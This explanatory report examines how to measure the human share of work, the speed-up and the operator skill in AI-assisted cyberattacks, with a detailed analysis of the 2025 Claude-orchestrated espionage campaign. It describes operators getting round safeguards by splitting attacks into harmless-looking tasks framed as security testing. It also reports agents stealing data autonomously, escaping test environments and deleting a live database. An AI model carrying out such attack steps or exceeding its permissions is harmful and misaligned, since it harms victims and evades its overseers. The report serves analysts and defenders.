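# Measuring the human share of effort in AI-assisted cyberattacks

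## What is being measured, and why

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an actual or attempted break-in to computer systems in which the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work. Companies that investigate these attacks have begun to state how much of the work AI did. The best-known figure comes from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credited AI with 80 to 90 percent of a spying operation. Google made a stronger claim in November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion that the company's analysts believe AI carried out with no human involvement at any stage. A month earlier, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) had described hackers as turning into "AI agent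 babysitters".

The claim that AI did most of an attack could refer to the hours of work, the number of commands sent to the victim's machines, or who made the decisions. None of these measures establishes that the attacker could not have managed without the AI, although readers can easily take the claim to mean that.

Most recorded attacks involving AI are far from fully automated. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of published reports, listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. By the ledger's grading, AI ran 25 on its own, ran 67 semi-autonomously, and assisted a person in the other 197. The ledger includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, so these proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

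### The stages of an intrusion

An attack involves several kinds of work, and AI rarely does an equal share of each. In this report, a campaign is one attacker's connected set of intrusions, from choosing targets to using whatever the intrusions yield. An operator is a person who directs or carries out an attack.

A criminal group that wants to extort money from a company first chooses a victim, weighing how much a company could pay against how well it defends itself. The group then does reconnaissance to learn what systems the company runs, who works there and where the weak points may be. It uses a weak point to get in, for instance by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into giving up a password. The first machine it reaches seldom holds anything valuable, so it moves through the network and collects more passwords and permissions on the way, which security specialists call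 lateral movement. It then finds the files that matter, copies them out, and profits through a ransom demand or a sale. A spy service would go through much the same stages but would read the stolen files for intelligence instead of making money from them.

Specialists break attacks down more finely. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (keeping a line open to the captured machine) and actions on objectives. Threat analysts also record their observations in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods. Its entry for the 2025 espionage campaign covers activity at about 30 organisations, from reconnaissance and vulnerability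 discovery to data analysis and exfiltration (copying data out).

The seven-stage chain has no separate stage for choosing the target, which people have tended to do themselves. In the espionage campaign, by Anthropic's account, human operators picked the targets and built the attack software, and Claude took over at reconnaissance. A count that starts at reconnaissance therefore misses some of the most consequential human work.

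### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Someone who asks a chatbot a question and acts on the answer is using a model this way, and still performs every action on the computer themselves.

An agent is a model that can act by using tools. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a network scanner. The model asks to use one of them, and the software carries out the request and returns the result. This loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, gets stuck or runs into a limit. A person may watch the whole process or check on it once a day.

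The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies tools, a memory of what has happened so far and standing instructions, and it may divide the work among several agents. It can matter as much as the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap scaffold then closed the gap.

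Scaffolds also make it harder to say who did the work, because much of the preparation happens before the attack begins. CyberInsider described a 2026 intrusion in which agents used files of predefined instructions to manage scans and resolve errors. Somebody had to prepare those files, and whether that counts as human effort in the attack depends on when the measurement starts.

An agent's autonomy is how far it acts without a person choosing or approving its steps. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts a six-level scale, from 0 to 5, from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At Level 1, tools carry out what a person has decided. At Level 2, a model suggests a plan and a person executes it. A Level 3 system can complete whole attack sequences in well-defined settings but hands unusual cases back to a person. A Level 4 system aims to do the full job with minimal human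 intervention, and a Level 5 system does every task in all conditions with nobody involved.

Mayoral-Vilches counts any point at which a person can veto the system as human involvement, which rules out the top of the scale. His main example is XBOW, an AI system that topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where researchers report software flaws. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. By his standard, that review means XBOW was not fully autonomous. It would be equally reasonable to say that XBOW was autonomous in finding flaws but not in reporting them, which is a good reason to assess each stage separately.

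In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches regarded Level 5 as an aspiration, and as late as February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no report of an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. That second statement is now out of date. Google's November case shows that an intrusion can run without any approval points, which are moments when the attack waits for a person's decision. One working system is still far from Level 5, which covers every task in all conditions. Otto also mentions that the attackers' code included a configuration file with instructions on where its user should enter access keys, so a person was involved before the intrusion, though not during it.

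Descriptions of the same case can differ considerably. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to break into networks and extort the victims. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, presented the case as automation of the entire attack process. Anthropic wrote that November that humans had been "very much still in the loop". Both descriptions may be defensible, since AI can take part in every stage while a person directs each one.

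### The three measures

The human share of effort is the part of a campaign's work that people do. It is meant to show how far an attacker still depends on staff. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, human involvement is a bottleneck, and attackers who got rid of it could operate at much greater scale. The figure depends on whether one counts time, actions, decisions or the labour that AI replaced.

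Campaign compression is how many times faster a campaign, or one stage of it, runs with AI than the same work would without it. It is meant to show how much time defenders have lost. Calculating it requires both the attack's duration and a baseline, which is the time the same people would have taken with the tools they had before. For example, CyberInsider relays a finding from Google that one financially motivated attacker built and launched a large operation to steal login details in less than six hours. That is probably fast, but its compression can't be calculated without a baseline, and attackers do not publish records of how long their earlier work took.

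The third measure, required operator skill, is the least expertise a person needs to reach a given result using a given AI system. It affects how many people could mount such an attack. This minimum is hard to infer from real cases because an expert's success with AI shows that their expertise was enough, but not how much less would have been enough. Anthropic wrote after the espionage campaign that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. That may well be right, but Anthropic was extrapolating from operators it believed were working for a state.

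The three measures resemble those Rodriguez and colleagues propose for testing models. To assess how much easier AI makes each stage of an attack, they suggest looking at the time taken against a human or non-AI baseline, the expertise needed, and how easily the AI can repeat a task across many targets. They also include the success rate, which the three measures leave out. This gap matters because speed and a small human share are of little use to an attacker whose code fails. Otto reports that after vendors fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) appeared within days. AI probably wrote most of them, and most did not work.

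The measures also don't have to change together. Schneier, Adkins and Evron argue that an AI agent can be useful to an attacker if it outperforms people in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. A campaign might take as long as before and still be a worse problem if the same operator can now run twenty at once.

### Uplift, autonomy and harm

People usually quote these figures to support larger claims, such as claims about uplift or autonomy. Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with the same attacker without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI puts sophisticated attacks within reach of more people, from throughput uplift, where it increases the scale and speed of attacks. Required operator skill relates mainly to capability uplift, and campaign compression to throughput uplift. The human share of effort is closer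 to a measure of autonomy, and high autonomy does not by itself imply uplift.

A tool that needs almost no human effort may still give attackers nothing new. A conventional vulnerability scanner, for example, crawls through a website unattended and flags whatever matches a list of known faults. Attackers have had such scanners for decades, so another one adds little to what they can achieve. Mayoral-Vilches would call the scanner automated rather than autonomous, because it follows preset patterns, and would keep "autonomous" for systems that adapt to situations their designers did not foresee. That distinction is useful when judging what a tool can do, but it does not make low human effort evidence of a new capability.

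A novice might use a chatbot to explain an error message, suggest what to look at next and repair a broken script, while typing every command themselves. The chatbot has no autonomy in this case, but the uplift it provides could still be the difference between failing and succeeding.

An attack can harm its victims without using AI. Rodriguez and colleagues list WannaCry and NotPetya among their examples of high-impact malware, and both spread around the world in 2017, before any of today's AI models existed. An attack can also use AI heavily and do less damage than the attackers hoped. The espionage campaign of 2025 went after roughly thirty targets and got into a small number of them.

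In some cases, the question of uplift has no clear meaning. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, a set of AI agents spent several days inside Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and stole data. The attack was autonomous and harmful, but there was no human attacker whose results one could compare with and without AI.

Researchers do not always distinguish uplift from what an AI agent can do alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets out to quantify uplift, in the sense of AI as a force multiplier for human adversaries. But it tests agents without a human adversary, on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contained hacking exercises solved by finding a hidden piece of text. The scores therefore measure what an agent can do alone, which is at best a proxy for how much it would help someone.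 An agent that keeps getting stuck may still be a great help to a person who can free it, while an expert may gain little more than saved time from an agent that solves every challenge.

### Who wants the figures

Threat analysts want to know which attackers to worry about. They used to judge a group partly by how many techniques it employed and what tools it used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), those signs have become less reliable because AI can now perform highly technical steps for an operator. The company regards the scaffold that an attacker builds as a more durable sign of high risk. A sound estimate of the human share and of the skill required would help analysts distinguish a formidable group from an ordinary one with good software.

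AI developers have to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. They need to know how much the model would add to what attackers can already get elsewhere, and they compare that with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have committed to take further precautions or hold the model back. A figure from a past attack helps only indirectly because it describes one set of operators using an older model.

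Regulators and legislators have to decide who is responsible for an attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking), the Federal Trade Commission's rules or a new federal law could make AI companies liable when their agents escape from test environments and break into other systems. For assigning responsibility, the decisions people made probably matter more than the hours they worked. For example, whether a person chose the victim matters even if the choice took only a minute.

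Defenders mostly want to know how long they have to act and where to spend their money. A firm that installs security updates once a month needs to know if attackers now exploit flaws within hours. Rodriguez and colleagues advise looking for bottlenecks, the stages that have required the most time, effort or knowledge from attackers, and asking whether AI reduces those requirements. An average over a whole campaign can hide the answer, because AI might do nine tenths of the labour and leave the hardest stage as hard as before.

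The evidence on these questions comes from companies' reports on single attacks, datasets of many incidents or banned accounts, and trials in which people attempt the same tasks with and without AI. Researchers also test models working alone, in capture-the-flag challenges or in cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising multi-step attacks), and build risk models that convert such results into expected harm. Reports from the field describe real attackers, but Bengio and colleagues caution that they rarely support a confident conclusion that AI caused a trend, because a rise in recorded attacks may only mean that defenders have become better at detecting them.

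## How one attack can yield very different figures

Suppose a criminal wants to break into a company's network and copy its customer records. An expert working without AI would need 100 hours. The criminal gives an AI agent the work that would have taken the expert 90 hours, and the agent finishes it in 3. The criminal does the other 10 hours of work. The two take turns, so the attack lasts 13 hours. Together they send 4,000 commands to the victim's machines, of which the criminal types 40. The attack also involves 25 decisions that could change its outcome, such as which company to target and when to start copying files. The agent makes 20 of these alone, and the attack pauses for the criminal to make the other 5.

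There are at least four reasonable ways to calculate the human share of this attack.

| What one counts | Formula | In the example | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Human hours ÷ (human hours + AI running time) | 10 ÷ 13 | 77% |
| Actions | Actions by people ÷ all actions | 40 ÷ 4,000 | 1% |
| Consequential decisions | Approval points ÷ all consequential decisions | 5 ÷ 25 | 20% |
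| Replaced labour | Human hours used ÷ expert hours the same result would take without AI | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |

Someone could therefore correctly say that AI did 23, 80, 90 or 99 percent of this attack. The 80 to 90 percent figure for the 2025 espionage campaign is just as ambiguous, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to "the effort", which could refer to any row of the table.

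### What each count captures

The share of working time is easy to understand, but it rises as AI agents get faster. If a better agent did its part in 20 minutes, the criminal's share would rise from 77 to 97 percent, even though the criminal did the same work. The figure also depends on how one counts agents that run side by side. Ten agents working together for 3 hours put in 30 agent-hours, which would lower the human share to 25 percent without changing the length of the attack.

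Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) deals with a version of this problem. The company tracked how long its coding tool, Claude Code, worked before stopping, and called this an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a more capable model could finish the same work sooner. Even the 99.9th-percentile stretch of work lasted about 42 minutes. Yet METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. The two figures are compatible because the five hours are how long a person would take, while the 42 minutes are how long Claude Code worked. METR also tested the model without users who might interrupt it.

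Investigators can often count actions directly from logs, which makes the human share of actions an attractive measure, but an action has no fixed size. If the agent had bundled its 3,960 commands into 40 scripts, and an analyst counted each script as one action, the human share would rise from 1 percent to 50 percent. The analyst would also have to decide whether an instruction to the AI counts as an action, which can change the share a good deal. TechRadar reports that in one real breach, the security company Gambit counted more than 1,000 prompts and more than 5,300 commands that AI executed.

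Decisions are probably the best guide to who controls an attack, but someone has to judge which ones were consequential. Approval points are also only one form of supervision. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions about 20 percent of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent of sessions. Yet the experienced users interrupted it in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Counting approvals would therefore miss supervision by an operator who watches and steps in, and would fully count approvals by an operator who doesn't understand what they are approving. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they relied on generic checks.

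The share of replaced labour is closest to what people usually mean when they say that AI did most of the work. It is also the only one of the four that depends on a number nobody has observed, the time an expert would have taken. The estimate should be for reaching the same result, whatever route the AI took. Suppose the agent went down several dead ends that an expert would have avoided, and an analyst counted them as another 60 expert hours. The baseline would grow to 160 hours and the human share would fall to 6 percent, because the agent's wasted effort would be counted as labour it had replaced.

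It isn't safe to convert one of these shares into another. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), which models when partial automation is more attractive than full automation, assumes that human work time is proportional to the number of decisions left to the person. That may be reasonable for a long series of similar judgements, but the decisions in an attack can take very different amounts of time. Choosing a victim might take a minute, while working out why the agent is stuck could take an afternoon. In the example, the criminal makes a fifth of the decisions but accounts for more than three quarters of the working time.

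### How much faster the attack runs

The same numbers give the campaign compression. Call the time without AI 1. AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it s times faster, so that part now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the compression, S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies it to people working with AI, where nobody can speed up the part that needs human judgement.

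In the example, p is 0.9 and s is 30, because the agent does 90 hours of work in 3. The compression is 1 / (0.1 + 0.03), or about 7.7. With p at 0.9, it cannot exceed 1 / (1 − p), which is 10, because the criminal's 10 hours would remain even if the agent were instantaneous. Doubling the agent's speed would raise the compression only to 8.7. If the agent kept its original speed but also did 5 of the criminal's 10 hours of work, the compression would reach 12.2.

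Real campaigns have more than two parts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) extends Amdahl's law to any number of stages, each with its own speed-up. Dividing each stage's share of the original time by its speed-up, adding the results and taking 1 over the total gives the overall speed-up. Averaging the speed-ups gives the wrong answer. In the example, where nine tenths of the work is sped up 30 times and the rest not at all, the average would be about 27, more than three times the true figure.

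The formula also assumes that people and AI take turns. If the criminal could do all 10 hours of human work while the agent was running, the attack would take 10 hours instead of 13.

Some of the time in an attack is spent waiting. An attacker who sends an employee a deceptive message has to wait for a reply, and AI does not make the employee answer sooner. If such waiting adds 48 hours to the campaign with or without AI, the campaign takes 61 hours with AI and 148 without it, and the compression falls to about 2.4. Even an agent that worked instantly would raise it only to about 2.6. Liang leaves these delays out of the model and treats them as a further limit, giving the example of clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI designs the drug.

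The agent's part of the attack is therefore 30 times faster, the work as a whole is 7.7 times faster, and the attack from beginning to end is 2.4 times faster. Defenders may care more about the time between the break-in and the theft, when the company has its best chance of noticing the intruder. If all the waiting comes before the break-in, that time could shrink by a factor of much more than 2.4.

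### What the person still has to do

An attack that takes 10 hours of human work instead of 100 may require just as much skill. Liang's model suggests why by dividing decisions into routine ones, which the agent can handle because they resemble what it has already learned, and novel ones, which need a person. If attacks follow that pattern, AI takes over the easier work first, and the 10 hours that remain may be the hardest of the original 100.

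They may also be trivial. The criminal might spend them diagnosing problems in an unfamiliar system that only an experienced intruder could solve, or restarting the agent and confirming routine steps. All four human shares could be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one would have to give the same agent to less experienced people and see who still gets the records.

The share of replaced labour can make AI look less important when a novice carries out an attack than when an expert does, even though the novice might have made no progress without it. A novice might take 30 hours over the part that an expert finishes in 10, which raises the human share from 10 to 30 percent.

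Using an agent may also create work that an expert working alone wouldn't have. Liang splits human effort into specifying what the agent should do, checking its output, correcting its mistakes and breaking the task into pieces it can manage. If these duties added 4 hours to the criminal's 10, the attack would take 17 hours and the compression would fall from 7.7 to 5.9.

A low human share doesn't prove that the attack succeeded either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents are known to issue irrelevant commands, lose track of the state of an operation and fail to recover from simple errors. Such mistakes add to the AI's action count. If the agent in the example had sent another 4,000 useless commands, the criminal's share of actions would have halved to 0.5 percent.

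*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested this trade-off outside security, using an agent that could ask for human help with game-like tasks such as crafting a stone pickaxe. Letting the agent fail three times before asking, instead of once, cut the human share from nearly 30 percent to 10 percent. But on tasks with many stages, too much independence made the agent more likely to reach a state from which it could not recover alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A falling human share can therefore accompany either better or worse results.

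The human share also depends on how reliable the operator needs the attack to be. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent. Errors also build up over a long task. Liang calculates that an agent with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. A criminal who can tolerate failing against most victims may let the agent run unchecked. A spy who must avoid detection by one ministry would probably check the agent's work much more often, which would raise the human share even with the same model.

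### Running several campaigns at once

If each campaign took 10 hours of human work instead of 100, the criminal could run ten campaigns with the labour that one used to take. Time spent waiting does not reduce that number, because the criminal can work on other victims in the meantime.

Robotics researchers have a way to estimate how many systems one person can manage at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich start with the time a person spends instructing a robot (interaction effort, or IE) and the time the robot can then work acceptably without attention (neglect tolerance, or NT). Each robot takes up a fraction IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time. The inverse of that fraction, which they call fan-out, is the number of robots the person can run at once.

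In the 13-hour attack, the fraction is 10/13, the same as the human share of working time, and the fan-out is 1.3. With 48 hours of waiting, the campaign needs attention for 10 hours out of 61, and the fan-out rises to about 6. The delay that cut the compression from 7.7 to 2.4 therefore lets the criminal run more campaigns at once. Total output is the same in both cases, roughly ten campaigns per 100 hours of the criminal's work.

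This is an upper estimate. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) similarly calculates that overseeing ten robots would take between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one person's time, depending on the task. But the paper extrapolates from tests of a single robot, and it cautions that an average does not rule out several robots needing help at once. Olsen and Goodrich also expect each robot to demand more effort as the number grows, because the person has to remember what all of them are doing. They add that extra robots are useless once there are too few targets for them all, and a criminal looking for victims who can pay might face the same limit.

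The calculation changes again if the attacker gives AI more work without personally doing more. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law, which keeps the division of the work fixed, with Gustafson's law, which lets the workload grow. Under Gustafson's law, the speed-up is (1 − P) + P × N, where P is the share of time spent on the accelerated part and N is how much faster that part runs. Suppose the criminal works for 10 hours and then leaves the agent running for 90, at 30 times an expert's speed. In 100 hours, they complete work that would take an expert 2,710 hours. The speed-up is about 27, and the ceiling of 10 no longer applies.

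That result holds only if the extra work needs no extra human attention. Searching a much larger pile of stolen files might qualify, but breaking into nine more companies probably wouldn't. Liang expects human effort to grow in proportion to the size of the task. In Liang's simulations, with 30 percent of decisions novel, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but doubling the size of the task still about doubled the human effort. Liang acknowledges that the simulations assume this proportionality, so their results can't confirm it. The assumption could fail if, for example, the agent learned during the task.

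### Work done in advance or by other people

The figures so far exclude work done before the attack began. Suppose the criminal first spent 60 hours building the scaffold that runs the agent. If all of that time counts towards this attack, the human share of replaced labour rises from 10 to 70 percent. If the criminal uses the scaffold for 20 campaigns and the time is split evenly among them, 3 hours count towards each campaign and the share is 13 percent. In general, with h human hours per campaign, F hours of set-up, n campaigns and a baseline of B expert hours, the share is (h + F/n) / B.

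There is a good case for counting the work of building and tuning a system somewhere. Olsen and Goodrich argue that reprogramming a robot is a form of interaction with it, and that some supposedly autonomous robots run unattended for only a small fraction of the time their operators spend on them. Mayoral-Vilches makes a similar point about the flaw-finding system XBOW, noting that people designed its prompts, built and integrated its attack tools, and spent months tuning it.

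Which figure to use depends on the question. The 10 percent figure is better for predicting how many more attacks the same criminal can launch, because the scaffold already exists. The 60 hours of set-up, and the skill they required, matter more for judging how easily a newcomer could start. Analysts who know the set-up time can report it separately, along with the number of campaigns it served. They should treat the baseline the same way, because experts working without AI also reuse tools. Counting the hours spent building the scaffold but not the hours spent building those tools would make AI look less useful than it is.

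Purchases can also change the figure. Suppose the criminal pays someone else for a way into the network and saves 4 of the 10 hours. The criminal's own share of replaced labour falls to 6 percent, although the AI does no more than before. Adding the seller's 4 hours brings the share back to 10 percent, but an investigator may see only a payment, and a seller with many customers may have done the work once for all of them. A bought scaffold also makes skill harder to measure, because it reduces what the buyer needs to know, and part of that reduction is due to whoever wrote the scaffold rather than to the model.

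AI companies may not see this labour at all. Anthropic warns that when an agent seems autonomous to the company, people may still be reviewing its work at a later stage that the company cannot observe. The company must also be unable to observe work that people did before they sent the first prompt.

### Coded levels of autonomy

Calculating any of these shares requires detailed records, which researchers who catalogue public incidents seldom have. They usually assign each incident to a level of autonomy instead. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events involving AI agents and related systems, including accidents and research demonstrations as well as attacks. They use four levels:

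- An assistant acts while a user is interacting with it and has no continuing task of its own. The registry's example is a flaw called EchoLeak, in which Microsoft's Copilot could leak data after retrieving a malicious email during a user's session.
- An approval-gated copilot needs explicit confirmation before a consequential action or a connection to a tool.
- A semi-autonomous agent takes several consequential steps without separate approval, but within a task that a user has delegated. The example is a coding agent on the platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database.
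- A fully autonomous agent runs continuously and acts without a person checking at the time, as a social media bot called Remoteli did when it selected and published text.

Kumar and colleagues code the authority the agent exercised in the event, not the maximum its makers advertise. This rule is sensible because a user may not let an agent do everything it can. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability, so the same model can work under close direction or with a user who merely observes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, apply a similar rule in chemistry, classifying agents by the outermost feedback loop they demonstrably complete, such as revising a design after a laboratory experiment.

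The invented attack would count as semi-autonomous, since the agent made 20 consequential decisions alone while carrying out a task the criminal set. The label needs no baseline and does not change if the agent sends useless commands. But it would also stay the same if the criminal worked for 50 hours instead of 10, so it can't show a gradual decline in human effort. Because the registry records the highest level of independent action in an event, one unsupervised stage can determine the label for a whole campaign.

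Levels from different studies are not interchangeable. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets out scales based on the tasks an agent performs, the AI's role and the user's role. It also includes an OECD scale based on whether a person must approve an action, can step in to stop it, or has no involvement. The criminal in the example had to approve 5 decisions. For the other 20, the level on the OECD scale depends on whether the criminal was watching.

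Lassiter and Bent also list two continuous measures, which would give very different results here. The rate of human intervention per task is 100 percent if the whole campaign counts as one task and repeated interventions count only once. The number of interventions per step is about 0.1 percent, based on 5 approvals in 4,000 commands.

Some databases don't grade how much AI contributed to an attack. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the event as an AI incident because the use of Claude contributed directly to the harm. An attack could meet that test whether AI did a tenth of the work or nine tenths.

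The levels do not measure danger, even when they are coded carefully. Among the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8 percent of assistant cases and 54 percent of fully autonomous agent cases. Much of that gap comes from how the events became public. Of the 83 assistant cases, 76 came from research demonstrations or responsible vulnerability disclosures, which rarely involve a victim. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level the same mix of sources, using all 487 records, the harm rates were 42 percent for assistants, 41 for approval-gated copilots, 34 for semi-autonomous agents and 45 for fully autonomous ones. These adjusted rates are uncertain because some are based on only one or two records. The labels may also contain errors. A second reviewer checked all of them but could see the first reviewer's choices, so it is not known how often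 two coders working independently would agree.

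## The 2025 espionage campaign and the 80 to 90 percent figure

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The Chinese embassy in the United States denied involvement, according to the BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks*.

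The operators had built a scaffold around Claude Code. When they entered a target, the scaffold divided the attack into small technical tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude and collected the results. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators presented the work as legitimate security testing, and each task looked harmless by itself.

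Anthropic credited AI with 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Its announcement added that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per "hacking campaign". "Campaign" probably means the work against one target here, because the full report describes Claude tracking several active campaigns separately. If so, completing the attacks on all 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 human decisions. The real number was presumably lower, since most attempts failed.

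Anthropic called the operation "AI-orchestrated". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) described it as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous".

### How Anthropic made the estimate

Anthropic cited the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity as evidence for the figure. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (Anthropic originally reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day.) The company also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out. It took this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information itself rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

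The request rates are good evidence that software was driving the attack, but much weaker evidence of how much of the work AI did. A conventional scanner can also send many requests per second. Some of the automation in this campaign was conventional, since the scaffold's own logic tracked the attack and managed the move between phases. So request rates can't separate what the model worked out from what the operators had programmed. To turn them into a percentage, Anthropic must have either chosen a unit of work or made an overall judgement, and it did not publish a counting rule.

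The company's wording doesn't make clear which unit it used. According to the full report, AI did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work", while people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The two ranges add up to 100 percent, but total effort ought to include choosing targets and building the scaffold, which are not tactical work. According to the announcement, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* noted the difference between the report and the announcement but could not tell whether it was only a rewording.

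Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave two more versions of the figure when he testified to Congress in December 2025 (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). In his written statement, he wrote that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks. In his spoken statement, he said that the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the work that had previously required humans. The first version is based on a count of tasks, while the second is closer to a measure of the labour replaced.

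Graham also gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, had already estimated in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that such work would need a team of about ten people. If one operator did what would otherwise take ten people the same length of time, the human share of replaced labour is 10 percent, or 9 percent if the ten would have worked in addition to the operator.

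Those results are close to the bottom of Anthropic's range, but the team size of ten is an estimate with no published basis. It also seems to leave out the people who built the scaffold. Klein called that work the hardest part of the system and said it was "human intensive".

Anthropic could directly observe only the group's use of Claude, not the time its operators spent planning, writing software without Claude or reading stolen files. It also found signs that the group later handed its access to additional teams, whose work would not appear in Claude's logs unless they used Claude too. Counting any of this work would raise the human share.

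If the attackers also used other AI models, the human share would be lower. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* warns that capable attackers can spread their work across several providers so that each sees only a fragment. Irregular, a security company that works with AI developers, was describing a possibility, not a finding from this case, but one provider's logs can't rule it out.

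Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham testified that it also took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays. Anthropic treated these habits as evidence of who the attackers were, but they also have some bearing on how autonomous the agent was. An agent that needs only a few minutes of attention every few hours could keep working through lunch and for part of the night. This one may have stopped at an approval point whenever nobody was there, or the operators may have preferred to watch it. If one operator had watched throughout, the human share of working time would have been about 50 percent, even if that person rarely typed anything.

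### What the report's own timings imply

The full report includes two example sequences with times for both Claude and the operators. In the first, Claude looks for a weakness in the target's systems, prepares a way to exploit it and, after a person approves, breaks in and explores. In the second, Claude goes through a database, extracts account details and sorts them by intelligence value, and a person approves what to take.

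| Sequence | Claude's time | Human time | Lowest human share | Highest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | 0.8% | 14% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | 1.4% | 14% |

The lowest share combines the shortest human time with the longest AI time, and the highest share does the reverse. But longer jobs probably took both Claude and the operators longer. Pairing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other gives a human share of 3 to 5 percent.

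Human time was therefore between 1 and 14 percent of the total, and probably near the lower end, while Anthropic put human involvement at 10 to 20 percent of total effort. If Anthropic's figure is a share of working time, the examples leave out some human work. To reach 10 to 20 percent, the operators' time would have to rise from 7 minutes to between 20 and 45 if both sequences were at their shortest, or from 30 minutes to between 67 and 150 if both were at their longest.

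One possible explanation for the gap is that the two examples cover only parts of a campaign that Anthropic divided into six phases. Anthropic wrote that human direction predominated in the first phase, when the operators chose targets and started the work. People also reviewed stolen credentials in a later phase. Anthropic didn't report how long either activity took, but counting that time would raise the human share.

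Anthropic may also have been counting tasks instead of time, as Graham's written statement suggests. The first example lists 14 actions by Claude and 2 by the operators, a human share of 12.5 percent. The second lists 9 and 2, or 18 percent. Both results fall within the stated range, though this could be a coincidence. Anthropic grouped Claude's 14 actions under five headings, and counting those headings instead would raise the human share to 29 percent.

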